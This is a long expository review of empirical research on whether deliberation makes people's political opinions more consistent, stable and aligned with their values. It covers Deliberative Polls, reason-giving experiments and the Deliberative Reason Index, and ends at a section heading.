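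Filling in the questionnaire twice could also have made forum participants more consistent, as it did with McGuire's students. Comparing their answers before and after the forum can't show how much of the gain came from this repetition.

Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, looked for the same effect in five British Deliberative Polls from the 1990s. Earlier analyses of these polls had focused on how many people changed their minds and in which direction. Sturgis and his colleagues instead measured how strongly answers to different questions were associated, and compared the first survey with later ones across a broad range of issues.

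Sturgis, Roberts and Allum found what Myers and Mendelberg describe as "inconsistent evidence of increased constraint" across deliberative polls. If people's opinions seem disconnected mainly because they have never thought about the subject, deliberation should have strengthened the associations between those opinions in every poll.

Results would probably vary somewhat between events even if every event had the same modest effect. With 301 participants, as in Manchester, a correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the standard error of a change between two surveys could be as high as 0.07. A rise from 0.30 to 0.42 on one pair of questions might therefore not be statistically significant, although averaging over many pairs would make it easier to detect. Deliberation may also have helped on some issues and not others.

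At events without a randomly assigned control group, such as the one in Manchester, answering the questionnaire again could also explain a stronger association.

One possible reason for the different results is that Deliberative Polls supply information as well as discussion. Gastil and Dillard's more educated participants already had more integrated views before the forums. On free speech, according to the student's notes, support for the two conservative choices correlated at 0.57 among people with at most a high school education, 0.61 among those who had been to college and 0.71 among those with graduate education. A weekend of briefing might bring the less educated groups closer to 0.71.

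But information doesn't seem to organise everyone's opinions. In three nationally representative American panels, people with high verbal ability held more constrained and stable attitudes if they were better informed. Among people with low verbal ability, those who consumed more political information often had less constrained and less stable attitudes. These associations come from everyday life, where nobody moderates the discussion or explains a difficult article. Still, they suggest that the same briefing booklet could help one participant connect two policies and leave another with unrelated facts. The average constraint across both participants might then barely change.

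### An experiment with a control group

Researchers in Finland tested the effect of discussion more directly in 2012. They first surveyed 4,681 people, using fourteen questions about immigration. They left out respondents with intermediate views and randomly assigned supporters and opponents of immigration to mixed groups, like-minded groups or a control group that did not deliberate. The analysis covers 207 people who took part in a discussion and 369 in the control group.

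People in the mixed groups were more willing to change their opinions, even if they had discussed immigration before. But discussion had little effect on the consistency of people's attitudes in either the mixed or the like-minded groups. Blumenau's experiment, in which people justified their answers without discussing them, found no appreciable effect on constraint either.

More opponents than supporters of immigration dropped out at the final stage, which left a few more like-minded groups of supporters than of opponents and complicates the results for those groups. The mixed groups and the control group had similar average opinions, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

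The Finnish result is better evidence about the effect of discussion than the American gains, because the control group answered the surveys without deliberating. But consistency had little room to improve in the experiment. The fourteen answers already formed a single dimension from opposition to support before anyone met. The experiment also left out people with intermediate scores, which probably removed many whose answers conflicted. Someone who wants more work permits but fewer refugees can score in the middle of the scale, and has more to reconcile than someone who gives fourteen favourable answers.

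The questionnaires at the American forums also measured a different kind of fit, because they asked about the same few competing choices that participants had discussed. A booklet that presents strict sentencing and social reform as rival answers to crime teaches readers that the two are rivals. In Finland, the researchers examined many opinions on one subject, all of which people could already sort into "for" and "against". If forum participants mainly learn to tell the choices apart, the gain in the American forums is compatible with the lack of one in Finland.

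### Opinions that fit a party

Some of the gain in the forums may have come from participants learning what liberals and conservatives think. *How Balanced Discussion Shapes Knowledge, Public Perceptions, and Attitudes* (Gastil, 2006) describes integration as bringing related beliefs into line within the left-right framework that dominates American politics. Gastil also doubts that integration requires a balanced discussion. Liberals and conservatives can each pick up cues from people on their own side, whichever side talks more.

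This makes constraint different from most benefits people hope to get from deliberation. A one-sided discussion should be much less useful than a balanced one if participants align their views by weighing the arguments, but it may work just as well if they listen mainly for what people like themselves believe. In that case, they would be picking up the ready-made packages of opinions that Converse described.

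Gastil and Dillard's coding shows how this might affect the results. According to the student's notes, they classed support for nuclear power as conservative and support for wind and solar as liberal. A participant who wants to cut pollution and concludes that the country needs all three has a good reason for her combination of views. But she weakens the negative correlation between the liberal and conservative choices, so she scores as less sophisticated on the measure of differentiation than someone who follows the usual division.

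People may also reorganise their opinions around something other than left and right. Myers and Mendelberg describe a study by Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) of 65 questions from several Deliberative Polls. Participants tended to adopt more egalitarian, cosmopolitan and collectively minded attitudes, but did not generally become more liberal. Someone who becomes more cosmopolitan might come to favour both foreign aid and free trade. On a scale that places these two positions at opposite ends, that change would count as a loss of constraint.

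Deliberation can also weaken the connection between party and opinion. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for how language models influence people's views, notes that Deliberative Polls can significantly depolarise opinion on complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to identity. In America in One Room, supporters of the two parties moved closer together over the weekend. If party loyalty caused opinions on different issues to correlate, such a shift should weaken those correlations.

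*Deliberative Distortions* gives a possible reason for depolarisation. Across 2,601 combinations of discussion group and issue from 21 Deliberative Polls, it finds slight tendencies for opinions within groups to become more alike and more moderate. It attributes this to outside influences on people's attitudes, which push opinions apart slightly more than they pull them together. Party campaigns could be one of those influences. If so, a weekend of listening to both sides would undo some of the constraint the campaigns had created.

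To see how much this could matter, suppose there are two parties of equal size whose members differ on taxes and immigration. Opinions on each issue have a standard deviation of one point within each party, and the gap between the party averages is the same on both issues.

| | Gap between party averages | Correlation within each party | Correlation across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 2 points | 0 | 0.50 |
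| The parties move closer together | 1 point | 0 | 0.20 |
| The parties move closer together, and members connect the issues | 1 point | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Before deliberation, you can't predict from one Democrat's view of taxes how her view of immigration differs from other Democrats' views. All of the constraint comes from differences between the parties. In the last row, people in both parties have begun to connect the two issues themselves, but the overall correlation has fallen from 0.50 to 0.44. A researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that deliberation had made opinions slightly less coherent.

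Convergence doesn't always lower a correlation. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which everyone moves towards the average by the same proportion, so people keep their order. If that happened on both issues, the correlation between them would stay the same. The correlation falls in the earlier example because the party averages move closer while members of each party remain as spread out as before.

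Constraint can still be valuable. Someone who notices that her reason for supporting one policy also applies to another improves her opinions by connecting them. Someone who shares a party's values but has no time to study water regulation may also do better by trusting the party's judgement than by guessing. But Myers and Mendelberg warn that constraint is not necessarily a sign of good opinions if it comes from ideological rigidity, and a rise in the correlation between opinions across the whole group doesn't rule out that cause.

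Researchers could learn more by calculating the correlations within each party, before and after the event, for both participants and controls. They would need to correct the correlations for random error. Party loyalty alone would be unlikely to explain a rise in the correlations among participants, though people might still have adopted the views of a faction within their party.

Researchers could go further by testing for what Coppock and Green call dynamic constraint. After the event, they could give a random half of the participants a strong new argument about one policy, such as evidence that a tax cut would cost far more than expected, and see whether those people also changed their views on spending without being prompted. If participants adjusted their related opinions more than controls who received the same argument, deliberation would have helped them connect the two issues by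 more than a party label. This standard is demanding, since even the elites in Coppock and Green's study did not meet it.

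## Giving reasons without discussion

A Deliberative Poll needs moderators, experts, briefing booklets and a few hundred people willing to give up a weekend. If people's opinions improve because they think harder rather than because they talk to each other, they could get the same benefit alone at home.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that each person has to weigh reasons in her own head, which he calls "deliberation within", and that conversation matters mainly because it prompts her to do so. In his book *Reflective Democracy*, he suggests that people could imagine being others they have heard or read about, and ask what those people would say about a proposal. Millions of people could do this without meeting.

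Some evidence for this comes from a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue, in which a small group of people heard evidence and then discussed it (Goodin and Niemeyer 2003, *When Does Deliberation Begin?*). The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information, which involved a lot of private reflection, than during the formal discussion. But they were also learning new facts in the information phase, which came first, when they had most to learn. A change of attitude also doesn't show that their views became more stable or coherent.

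To isolate reflection, researchers have to make people think without telling them anything new. Two survey experiments have tried to do this.

### Stopping to think before answering

The first was part of Zaller and Feldman's 1987 study. A randomly chosen half of the respondents described their thoughts after answering each question, and the other half described them before answering.

In one question, interviewers asked whether the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living or let each person get ahead on their own. People in the "stop-and-think" group first said what came to mind about the government guaranteeing a good standard of living, then what came to mind about people getting ahead on their own. After that, the interviewer reread the question and recorded their answer. The other two questions were about government services and aid to black Americans.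 Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and 360 a month later, using the same procedure both times.

The stop-and-think group made an average of 3.7 relevant comments on each issue, compared with 2.9 in the other group. If the sampling model is right, the stop-and-think group's answers should therefore have been more stable and more consistent with their other views.

Zaller and Feldman tested the fit by using a scale of people's general views on equality, individualism and ideology to predict their answers on the three issues. Among the 40 per cent of respondents who knew most about politics, the scale had twice as large an effect on the answers of those who had stopped to think as on the answers of those who had not. Among the 40 per cent who knew least, the effect was slightly smaller for those who had stopped to think, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

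Stability didn't improve at all. The table averages the correlations between people's answers in May and June across the three issues.

| Political awareness | Explained after answering | Stopped to think first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Middle | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| High | 0.67 | 0.66 |

These figures come from an unfair comparison, so they are weak evidence that thinking first made most people's answers less stable. The interviewers offered a "no interest" option only to people who explained their answers afterwards. Among the least politically aware, 38 per cent of that group gave no opinion, compared with 4 per cent of the stop-and-think group. The comparison group therefore lost many of the people whose answers would have been least stable. This bias would also have made the comparison group's views look more consistent, so Zaller and Feldman think the gain in consistency among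 well-informed people is probably real.

The experiment had other weaknesses. Each correlation was based on only 29 to 62 people, and Blumenau notes that the overall fall in stability was not statistically significant. The comparison group also talked about its reasons, but later, which may have made its June answers more stable. In their first report on the data, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), Zaller and Feldman observed that answers to these three questions were unusually stable, which they attributed to the short gap between interviews and to people having discussed their ideas.

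Blumenau adds that the interviewers asked people what they associated with certain phrases, rather than asking them to justify their opinions. Zaller concluded in 1992 that his predictions about extra thought "cannot be said to have been adequately tested".

The falls in stability might still be real. Zaller and Feldman cite laboratory work by the psychologist Timothy Wilson suggesting that people who explain their attitudes rely too much on thoughts and too little on feelings. That shift could especially disrupt the answers of people who know little about politics, if they usually answer from their feelings.

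The gain in consistency may also have come without careful thought, if the stop-and-think questions reminded well-informed people which side they were on. Zaller and Feldman describe an experiment by Michael Milburn in which people said everything that came to mind when they thought of a liberal or a conservative. Their later answers on policy were more consistent, but only if they already leaned one way. Vincent Price found a similar effect after just asking people to place themselves on a liberal-conservative scale.

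### A larger experiment in Britain

Blumenau's experiment avoided most of these problems. He registered his analysis plan in advance. The polling company Opinium surveyed 3,010 people in Britain online in January 2022, then surveyed 2,545 of them again in May and June, along with 1,438 new people.

The survey covered six issues: unemployment support, the top rate of income tax, the minimum wage, zero-hours contracts (which guarantee no work), transgender rights and offensive speech. Each person answered questions on four of them. A randomly chosen half first had to type out the reasons for their view, with instructions to think very carefully and give as many as possible. They then chose one of five policies. For example, the options for the tax rate on incomes above £150,000 ranged from 35 to 60 per cent, when the existing rate was 45 per cent. The control group read the same introduction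 and chose a policy without giving reasons.

People who gave reasons in January did so again in the second survey. Blumenau measured stability between the two surveys and constraint across all fifteen pairs of issues. Before the experiment, he also picked three pairs to which the same reasons might apply: unemployment support and the top tax rate, the minimum wage and zero-hours contracts, and transgender rights and offensive speech.

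The table shows how much higher the average correlation was among people who gave reasons than among controls.

| Measure | Respondents | Difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | First sample, across both surveys | 0.007 | −0.039 to 0.049 |
| Constraint, all fifteen pairs | First sample, January | 0.086 | 0.013 to 0.149 |
| Constraint, all fifteen pairs | First sample, May and June | 0.100 | 0.019 to 0.175 |
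| Constraint, all fifteen pairs | New sample, May and June | 0.005 | −0.067 to 0.090 |
| Constraint, three related pairs | First sample, January | −0.010 | −0.083 to 0.064 |
| Constraint, three related pairs | First sample, May and June | 0.026 | −0.069 to 0.119 |
| Constraint, three related pairs | New sample, May and June | −0.132 | −0.278 to 0.032 |

Giving reasons made almost no difference on average to how stable people's answers were, and it didn't significantly increase stability on any single issue. Answers on zero-hours contracts seemed to become less stable.

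The evidence on constraint is less clear. The two gains in the first sample are not independent, because they come from the same people in the same groups. Blumenau gives more weight to the new sample, which did not show the gain, and concludes that giving reasons has no appreciable effect. But that sample was about half the size of the first, and its interval includes 0.086. Combining the January result with the new sample's, weighted by precision, gives a gain of about 0.05, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.10, so a small average gain is still possible.

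Any gain probably didn't come from people noticing that a reason for one policy also supported another. If they had, the correlations should have risen most for the three related pairs, but those correlations didn't rise significantly in either sample. The largest gains in the first sample came from pairs that combined a social issue with an economic one. For example, the correlation between views on transgender rights and zero-hours contracts was 0.334 higher in January among people who gave reasons. Thinking about reasons may have reminded some people that they were on the left or the right, as in the experiments by Milburn and Price. But Blumenau did not find the same pattern in the new sample, so it may be due to chance.

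Giving reasons also had no significant effect on how much people disagreed with one another in any survey, although under the sampling model it should have reduced disagreement. Blumenau measured disagreement as the average distance between individual answers and the overall mean.

He also found little sign that the effects depended on how much attention people said they paid to politics. This doesn't quite contradict the 1987 result for well-informed people, because Zaller and Feldman tested what respondents knew instead of asking how closely they followed politics.

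### Whether a minute is enough

The most obvious objection is that people barely deliberated, but Blumenau argues that they took the task seriously. The typical respondent who gave reasons spent 69 seconds on an issue before choosing a policy, compared with 6 seconds in the control group, which he considers a large difference. The median reply was 15 to 22 words long, depending on the issue. The reasons were relevant, and supporters and opponents of a policy used predictably different words. His results also held among only those who had spent longer on the task.

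But participants may have spent much of the extra time typing. Someone who types 30 words a minute needs 30 to 44 seconds to write 15 to 22 words, which leaves less than 40 seconds for reading and thinking. A reply of that length might contain only one or two reasons, and someone who answers immediately may have the same ones in mind. Blumenau's results therefore show that a brief request for reasons does little, but they don't show what an hour of private thought would do.

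The four or five months between surveys are less of a problem. Blumenau accepts that the effect of giving reasons in January could have faded by May, but people in the treatment group gave reasons again before their second answer. If thinking longer makes each answer a better average of a person's considerations, both answers should have been more reliable, whether or not people remembered the first exercise. Real changes of opinion between the surveys would have hidden only some of the gain.

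Writing reasons takes effort, so some less motivated people may have skipped questions or left the survey. Blumenau points out that this would probably have made the rest of the treatment group look more consistent and stable than they were, which would have biased the study towards finding an effect. His results barely changed when he adjusted for people who dropped out. The groups also had similar rates of "don't know" answers, so his comparison avoids the main flaw in the 1987 experiment.

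Blumenau gave respondents no new facts or opposing arguments because he wanted to test the effect of giving reasons separately from the rest of deliberation. He concludes that giving reasons on one's own cannot explain the benefits of deliberation that others have found.

### Private and public deliberation compared

Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, compared private deliberation with discussion more directly. In 2017, they worked with two US senators to recruit the senators' constituents for an experiment on immigration reform. They analysed 402 participants in three randomly assigned groups:

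- 198 people joined moderated online discussions by text chat, in groups of two to nine. They watched short videos, considered the pros and cons of several policies and discussed them for 45 minutes to an hour.
- 102 people deliberated alone. They worked through the same material and the same trade-offs in an online questionnaire, which made them spend a minimum time on each screen.
- 102 people in a control group had access to the same material but could skip it.

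Afterwards, everyone answered 41 questions covering nine outcomes, including what they thought of the session, whether they felt they had changed their minds, their knowledge of immigration, their emotions and their trust in government. On average, the people who deliberated alone scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the control group, and those who took part in discussions scored 5.8 points higher. The difference between the two deliberating groups was statistically significant.

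Discussion's clearest advantages were in how people felt about the experience. It raised their opinion of the session by 10 points, compared with 4 for private deliberation, and their sense of having changed their minds by 9 points, compared with 5. The exception was knowledge, where private deliberation raised scores on a factual quiz by 7 points and discussion raised them by 4, though this difference could be due to chance.

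The nine outcomes Minozzi and colleagues measured didn't include whether people's views on different policies fitted together better, or whether people gave the same answers when asked again later. Someone who feels she has changed her mind may have reached a settled view or may just be less sure of her old one. The experiment therefore can't show whether discussion succeeds where Blumenau's solitary exercise failed.

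The discussion groups differed from the people who deliberated alone in more than whether they talked. Those who deliberated alone finished in 10 to 20 minutes, so the discussion groups spent several times as long on the subject. People in the discussion groups also had to turn up at a fixed time, so those who took part were probably more interested to begin with. Minozzi and colleagues weighted the groups to make them similar on the characteristics they had measured, such as education and interest in politics. They also warn that in a sample of this size, some of the significant effects may be overestimates.

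### What remains of the sampling model

Blumenau thinks his results cast doubt on the idea that people construct their opinions by sampling considerations. How much doubt they cast depends on how many considerations people use when they answer quickly. The model described earlier roughly predicts what he should have found. If considerations vary as much within a person as average positions vary between people, and nobody's average position changes, the correlation between two answers based on J considerations each should be J / (J + 1).

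| Considerations behind each answer | Expected rise in stability |
|---|---|
| 2 instead of 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 instead of 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 instead of 3 | 0.05 |

The top of Blumenau's interval for stability is 0.049, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people normally answer from a single consideration and a minute's thought adds even one more that is independent of it. Going from one consideration to two would also raise a measured correlation between issues from 0.25 to 0.33 if the true correlation were 0.50. That increase is close to the gain in constraint Blumenau found in his first sample, but the model predicts a rise in stability twice that size, and he found none.

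Blumenau allows that people may instead recall the same reasons every time. In that case their answers should already be stable, and the instability would have to come from something else, such as vague questions or the randomness that Jenke and King describe.

Another possibility is that the considerations people recall in one sitting aren't independent. In their 1987 report, Zaller and Feldman suggest that one dominant consideration may settle each answer. A person who starts by thinking about failing schools may go on to think of overcrowded classrooms and underpaid teachers, and never get to the size of the government. If considerations in the same sitting correlate at r, the variance of their average is

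s² × [1 + (J − 1)r] / J.

With r = 0.8, an answer based on four considerations has 85 per cent of the variance of an answer based on one. Stability would rise only from 0.50 to about 0.54, which is within Blumenau's interval. In this version of the model, people still sample considerations and their answers still change from month to month, but asking them for more reasons hardly makes those answers more stable, because the new reasons are mostly similar to the ones they already had.

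Blumenau's results fit this explanation and the reasons-as-rationalizations view equally well. But if one-sided recall is the problem, a well-chosen opposing argument should make people's answers steadier by bringing the other side of the issue to mind. If reasons only justify a feeling, the argument should have much less effect.

In Goodin's proposal, a person imagines what others would say, so she has to think of arguments that she would not have raised herself. Blumenau didn't test this, because he asked people for reasons that supported their own view.

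## Values and policies: whether choices come to match what people say they care about

People can give reasons for a policy and still choose one that serves their values badly. Value-policy consistency is how well people's policy choices match the values and beliefs they state. To judge it, a researcher has to ask what people believe about a policy's effects as well as what they value. For example, someone who wants to protect a rainforest could seem inconsistent if she supports paving the dirt road that runs through it, but she may believe that paving the road would send less mud into the rivers.

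Constraint does not show that people's policy choices match their values. Someone who copies all her positions from a party has highly constrained opinions, whether or not those positions serve what she cares about.

Researchers have measured value-policy consistency in two ways. One is to test how well people's stated values predict their policy choices before and after deliberation. The other is to compare pairs of people to see whether those who agree about the relevant considerations also agree about the policies.

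Both measures estimate the link between values and policies from people's answers. If everyone who wanted to protect the rainforest wrongly thought that paving the road would help, either measure could show high consistency. A high score shows that values and policies are connected in a regular way, but researchers have to check separately whether the connection makes sense.

### Predicting attitudes from predispositions

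EuroPolis was a Deliberative Poll on immigration, climate change and the European Union, held around the time of the 2009 European Parliament elections. In *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, Smets and Isernia compared 333 participants with a control group of 729 people who were not invited. Participants completed surveys before the event, on arrival, at the end and after the elections. The control group completed only the first and last surveys.

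Smets and Isernia studied what drives people's attitudes when they deliberate. Different theories attribute these attitudes to how closely people follow politics, what they learn, or their predispositions, meaning lasting values and leanings. For immigration, they measured predispositions with a five-point index of hostility to immigrants, based on questions such as whether illegal immigrants should have access to health care and whether immigration increases crime. They used this index to predict how far people saw immigration as a cultural or an economic threat, on scales from 0 to 10. For the EU, they used people's sense of being European. For climate change, they had no more specific measure, so they used people's left-right position.

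The table gives the slopes from their simpler models. A slope of 1.25 means that people who differed by one point in hostility differed, on average, by 1.25 points in how threatening they found immigration.

| Attitude | Participants, before | Participants, after the elections | Controls, before | Controls, after the elections | Participants' change minus controls' (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
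| Immigration as a cultural threat | 1.25 | 1.39 | 0.77 | 1.09 | −0.19 (0.20) |
| Immigration as an economic threat | 1.07 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.07 (0.20) |
| Benefits of EU membership | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.05 (0.03) |
| Economy before climate | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 (0.10) |

Smets and Isernia conclude that deliberation strengthened the link between people's predispositions and their attitudes to immigration, while it made their views on the EU and climate change more nuanced. Their figures don't support the first claim. Before the event, the participants' attitudes were already more closely tied to their hostility than the controls' were, and on the cultural threat the link strengthened more among the controls. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

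The large difference between the groups existed before the event, so participation can't have caused it. It reflects who accepted the invitation. Smets and Isernia still became more confident that participation had caused the differences, because most of them remained after they weighted the two groups to match on age, gender and education.

The analysis of the participants alone, over all four surveys, is also inconclusive. The link between hostility and attitudes to immigration strengthened slightly, but not significantly. The link between feeling European and valuing EU membership weakened slightly, and the change was significant in one model. On climate change, the link changed significantly in one model but not in the other.

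Their more general finding, that predispositions predicted attitudes much better than knowledge did, is better supported and held for both participants and controls. The participants' average score on a six-question quiz rose from 1.2 to 2.1, while the controls stayed at about 1, but knowledge had little bearing on attitudes. Yet a model with predispositions, education and time explained at most a quarter of the variation in participants' attitudes, so much of what people thought about immigration, the EU or the climate did not follow from the values that Smets and Isernia had measured.

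The controls took part in no discussion, so their tighter link on the cultural threat also needs explaining. Smets and Isernia suggest that an election campaign can have some of the same effects as deliberation by making people think about public issues. That is possible, but the controls were also answering the questions for the second time. If they answered the hostility questions less carefully the first time, random error in the index would have flattened the first slope.

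### Comparing people in pairs

To predict attitudes from values, researchers must choose which values should matter. Smets and Isernia had to use left-right position to predict views on climate, though someone on the right may worry a great deal about it. With the second measure, researchers ask people about many considerations at once, so they don't have to choose a single predictor.

*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) introduced the idea behind measuring whether people's policy preferences are consistent with their values and beliefs. People can be consistent in this sense and still disagree about a policy, provided that their disagreement reflects a difference in what they value or believe. The measure therefore doesn't require unanimity, which many people take to be the aim of deliberation and which the paper calls the most commonly cited ideal outcome and also the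 most controversial.

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, turn the idea into a score called the Deliberative Reason Index. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Each participant sorts about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, from those she agrees with most to those she agrees with least. The statements cover values, factual beliefs and feelings such as distrust of large companies.
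2. Each participant ranks a short list of policies, usually fewer than ten.
3. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate the correlation between their answers on the statements (c) and the correlation between their policy rankings (p). They plot the two correlations against each other and measure how far the point lies from the line on which c and p are equal.
4. They combine each person's distances from everyone else into an individual score, with smaller distances counting as better, and average the individual scores to get a score for the group.

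Measured at right angles to the line, the distance for a pair is

d = |c − p| / √2.

A group answering at random scores about 0, and most real groups score between 0 and 1. The score can be negative if people who think alike tend to choose opposite policies.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are discussing a rough road through a rainforest. Ann ranks five options from best to worst: close the road, repair its worst spots, leave it alone, upgrade it to a better dirt road, pave it. Ben's order is repair, leave alone, close, upgrade, pave. Carl's is upgrade, pave, repair, leave alone, close. With five options, the rank correlation is 1 minus one-twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. Ann and Ben's squared differences add up to 6, so their rankings correlate at 0.70. Ann and Carl's add up to 36, so their correlation is −0.80.

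| Pair | Agreement on considerations (c) | Agreement on policies (p) | Distance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Ann and Carl | 0.70 | −0.80 | 1.06 |
| Ann and Carl, if they also saw the issue in opposite ways | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |

Ann and Ben are a consistent pair. Ann and Carl are inconsistent because they see the issue similarly but want nearly opposite things. The pair in the last row disagrees just as strongly about the road, but their different views of the issue explain the disagreement.

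This makes the index a property of a group. Ann has no score on her own, and her score can change when someone else changes his mind. If she has an unusual but well-considered reason for wanting the road closed, her distances from the others may be large, and she will then score as a poor reasoner. The Shakers, who avoided the world but loved machinery, would probably also have scored poorly in a group of ordinary Americans.

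The index also gives every statement the same weight. Ann and Carl might agree on 29 statements out of 30 and differ only on whether anyone should build anything in a World Heritage area. If that statement decides the matter for Ann, their opposite rankings make sense, but the index counts them as inconsistent.

The choice of statements also affects how much two people appear to agree. Suppose two people rate 20 contested statements. Each person's ratings average neutral with a standard deviation of one point, and the two sets are uncorrelated. If the researchers add ten statements that both people rate two points above neutral, the correlation across all 30 is 0.57. The pair now seems to agree on the issue, although neither person has changed a view. Using the same list before and after deliberation makes the two scores comparable, but the starting score still depends partly on how many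 uncontroversial statements the list contains.

With few policies to rank, Ann and Ben could also easily have matched by chance, because the correlation between two random rankings of five options has a standard deviation of 0.50. Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026) provide a test for this in *deliberr*, a software package for calculating the index. The test shuffles the answers many times to break the links between considerations and policies, and counts how often the shuffled data give an index at least as high as the real data.

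### The Bloomfield Track

The largest improvement that Niemeyer and colleagues report comes from a real dispute over whether to develop the Bloomfield Track, a road through the World Heritage-listed Daintree rainforest in far north Queensland. Twelve citizens met as a jury for four days. They ranked five options, from paving the track to closing it and restoring the land. They also sorted statements such as "Erosion from the Bloomfield Track is permanently damaging the coral reefs" and "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism."

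At the start, the jury scored −0.07, about what random answers would produce. The jurors agreed fairly well on the considerations but not on what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues blame the public debate, in which misleading claims from both environmental and development interests had divided people and drawn attention away from concerns they shared. By the end, the jurors' agreement on policy had risen to match their agreement on the considerations, and the score was 0.49.

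On this account, the dispute over the track had become a matter of which side people were on. When the jurors considered their other concerns about it, they found that they wanted similar things. If so, deliberation improved their choices without giving them new values.

Social pressure to conform is another possible explanation. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that it should lower the index, because people would move closer on policies without moving closer on considerations. That holds for a group whose policy rankings already agree at least as well as its views of the issue, but the Bloomfield jury's rankings agreed less well than its views. If two jurors' considerations correlated at 0.60 and their rankings at 0, the pair's distance was 0.42. If one then copied the other's policy views until their rankings also correlated at 0.60, the distance would fall to zero, even if neither had thought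 about the considerations.

Niemeyer and colleagues reply that the jurors filled in the questionnaires privately, so they gained nothing socially by conforming. This applies to the Bloomfield jury, though people can be persuaded by a majority and still hold the new opinion in private. Their second reply is that in other forums, pairs who continued to disagree on both considerations and policies also moved closer to the line, which pressure to agree wouldn't explain. That is good evidence about those forums, but weaker evidence about a jury that ended close to consensus.

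Goodin and Niemeyer found that attitudes in the same jury changed more during the information phase than in the formal discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from learning about the track. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that information can raise the index and that its effect is hard to separate from discussion's, but they judge discussion to be at least as important.

### Nineteen forums

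The Bloomfield jury is an extreme case. Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, all in Western countries, using surveys completed by 387 people. Seventeen of the forums consisted of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders, people with a direct interest in the issue. The index rose in 16 forums and fell in three. The average rise was 0.14. In a model that allows for differences between forums, taking part raised the index by an estimated 0.11, from a starting level of about 0.32.

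The rise was significant at the 5 per cent level in 11 of the 19 forums, on a one-sided test for improvement. Even this may overstate the evidence, because each pair's distance counts towards both people's scores, so the scores aren't independent. Some forums also had many missing answers. The analysis includes 52 of the 152 members of the Australian Citizens' Parliament and 41 of the 165 people who discussed a bridge in Fremantle.

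Only two of the studies had control groups, which answered the same surveys at the same times without deliberating.

| Group | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala, with a briefing on how to deliberate | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 | +0.19 |
| Uppsala, with more extensive preparation | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 | +0.24 |
| Uppsala, control group | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 17 | 0.34 | 0.47 | +0.13 |
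| Genome editing, control group | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 | +0.02 |

The Uppsala results are the best evidence that deliberation makes people's policy preferences fit their considerations more closely. Both groups improved by over 0.30 relative to the controls, and repeating the survey can't explain that. The genome editing jury improved by only 0.11 more than its control group, which could be due to chance, since the Uppsala control group's score moved by 0.12 without any deliberation. The other 16 forums had no control group, so some of their gains may come from answering the questions twice.

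Niemeyer and colleagues also looked at what the more successful forums had in common. The clearest factor was group building, which means activities at the start that prepare people to work together. They graded it from 1, where participants had almost no introduction, to 5, where participants worked out their own discussion rules and had mindfulness training. The average changes, calculated from each forum's results, rise steadily with the level of group building.

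| Level of group building | Forums | Average change in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | 1 | −0.13 |
| 2. Introductions | 3 | +0.04 |
| 3. Briefing on the norms of deliberation | 4 | +0.13 |
| 4. Participants set their own norms | 10 | +0.20 |
| 5. The same, with mindfulness training | 1 | +0.24 |

Niemeyer and colleagues suggest that group building helps people trust each other and take opposing arguments seriously. They find that it matters most on complex issues, which are otherwise harder to reason about. But the model behind that finding uses six terms to describe the differences between just 16 forums, so the details could easily change with more data. Organisers who put more effort into group building may also run better forums in other ways. In Uppsala, where the two deliberating groups discussed the same issue for the same three days, the group with more preparation improved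 only 0.05 more than the other.

Longer forums did not do better overall, and neither did forums with more influence over policy, although people often expect participants to take a task more seriously when it has consequences. Niemeyer and colleagues think that influence may tempt people to argue strategically. In one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers were present and left when they realised their views would not prevail. The group's deliberative reason improved after they left. Their departure may have made discussion easier, but it also shows that a group's score can depend on which members stay.

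Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss forums on climate protection to 19 from the earlier work. Two of the researchers were also the same, so the paper extends that work and is not an independent replication. The average improvement was large, at 0.89 standard deviations. Fourteen of the 22 forums improved significantly, and one got significantly worse.

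The effects differed between forums far more than chance would explain. Given the variation Veri and Niemeyer report, the true effect in a similar new forum could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 2.4 standard deviations, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular forum.

The researchers looked for combinations of conditions that went with good or bad results. Ordinary citizens improved when they had plenty of time and group building, no final vote, and little influence on policy. They also improved on simple issues where their decision counted. Results were weak when stakeholders had a lot of influence, and when a short forum with little group building ended in a vote. In Valsamoggia, Italy, the organisers of a two-day forum improvised a vote, participants retreated to fixed positions, and the index fell from 0.36 to 0.31.

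Voting may well discourage people from connecting their policy choices to their reasons, since they vote only on the policy. But none of the 22 forums combined voting with extensive group building, so Veri and Niemeyer can't tell whether voting weakened this connection or the forums that held votes prepared people badly.

### Whether the values or the policies moved

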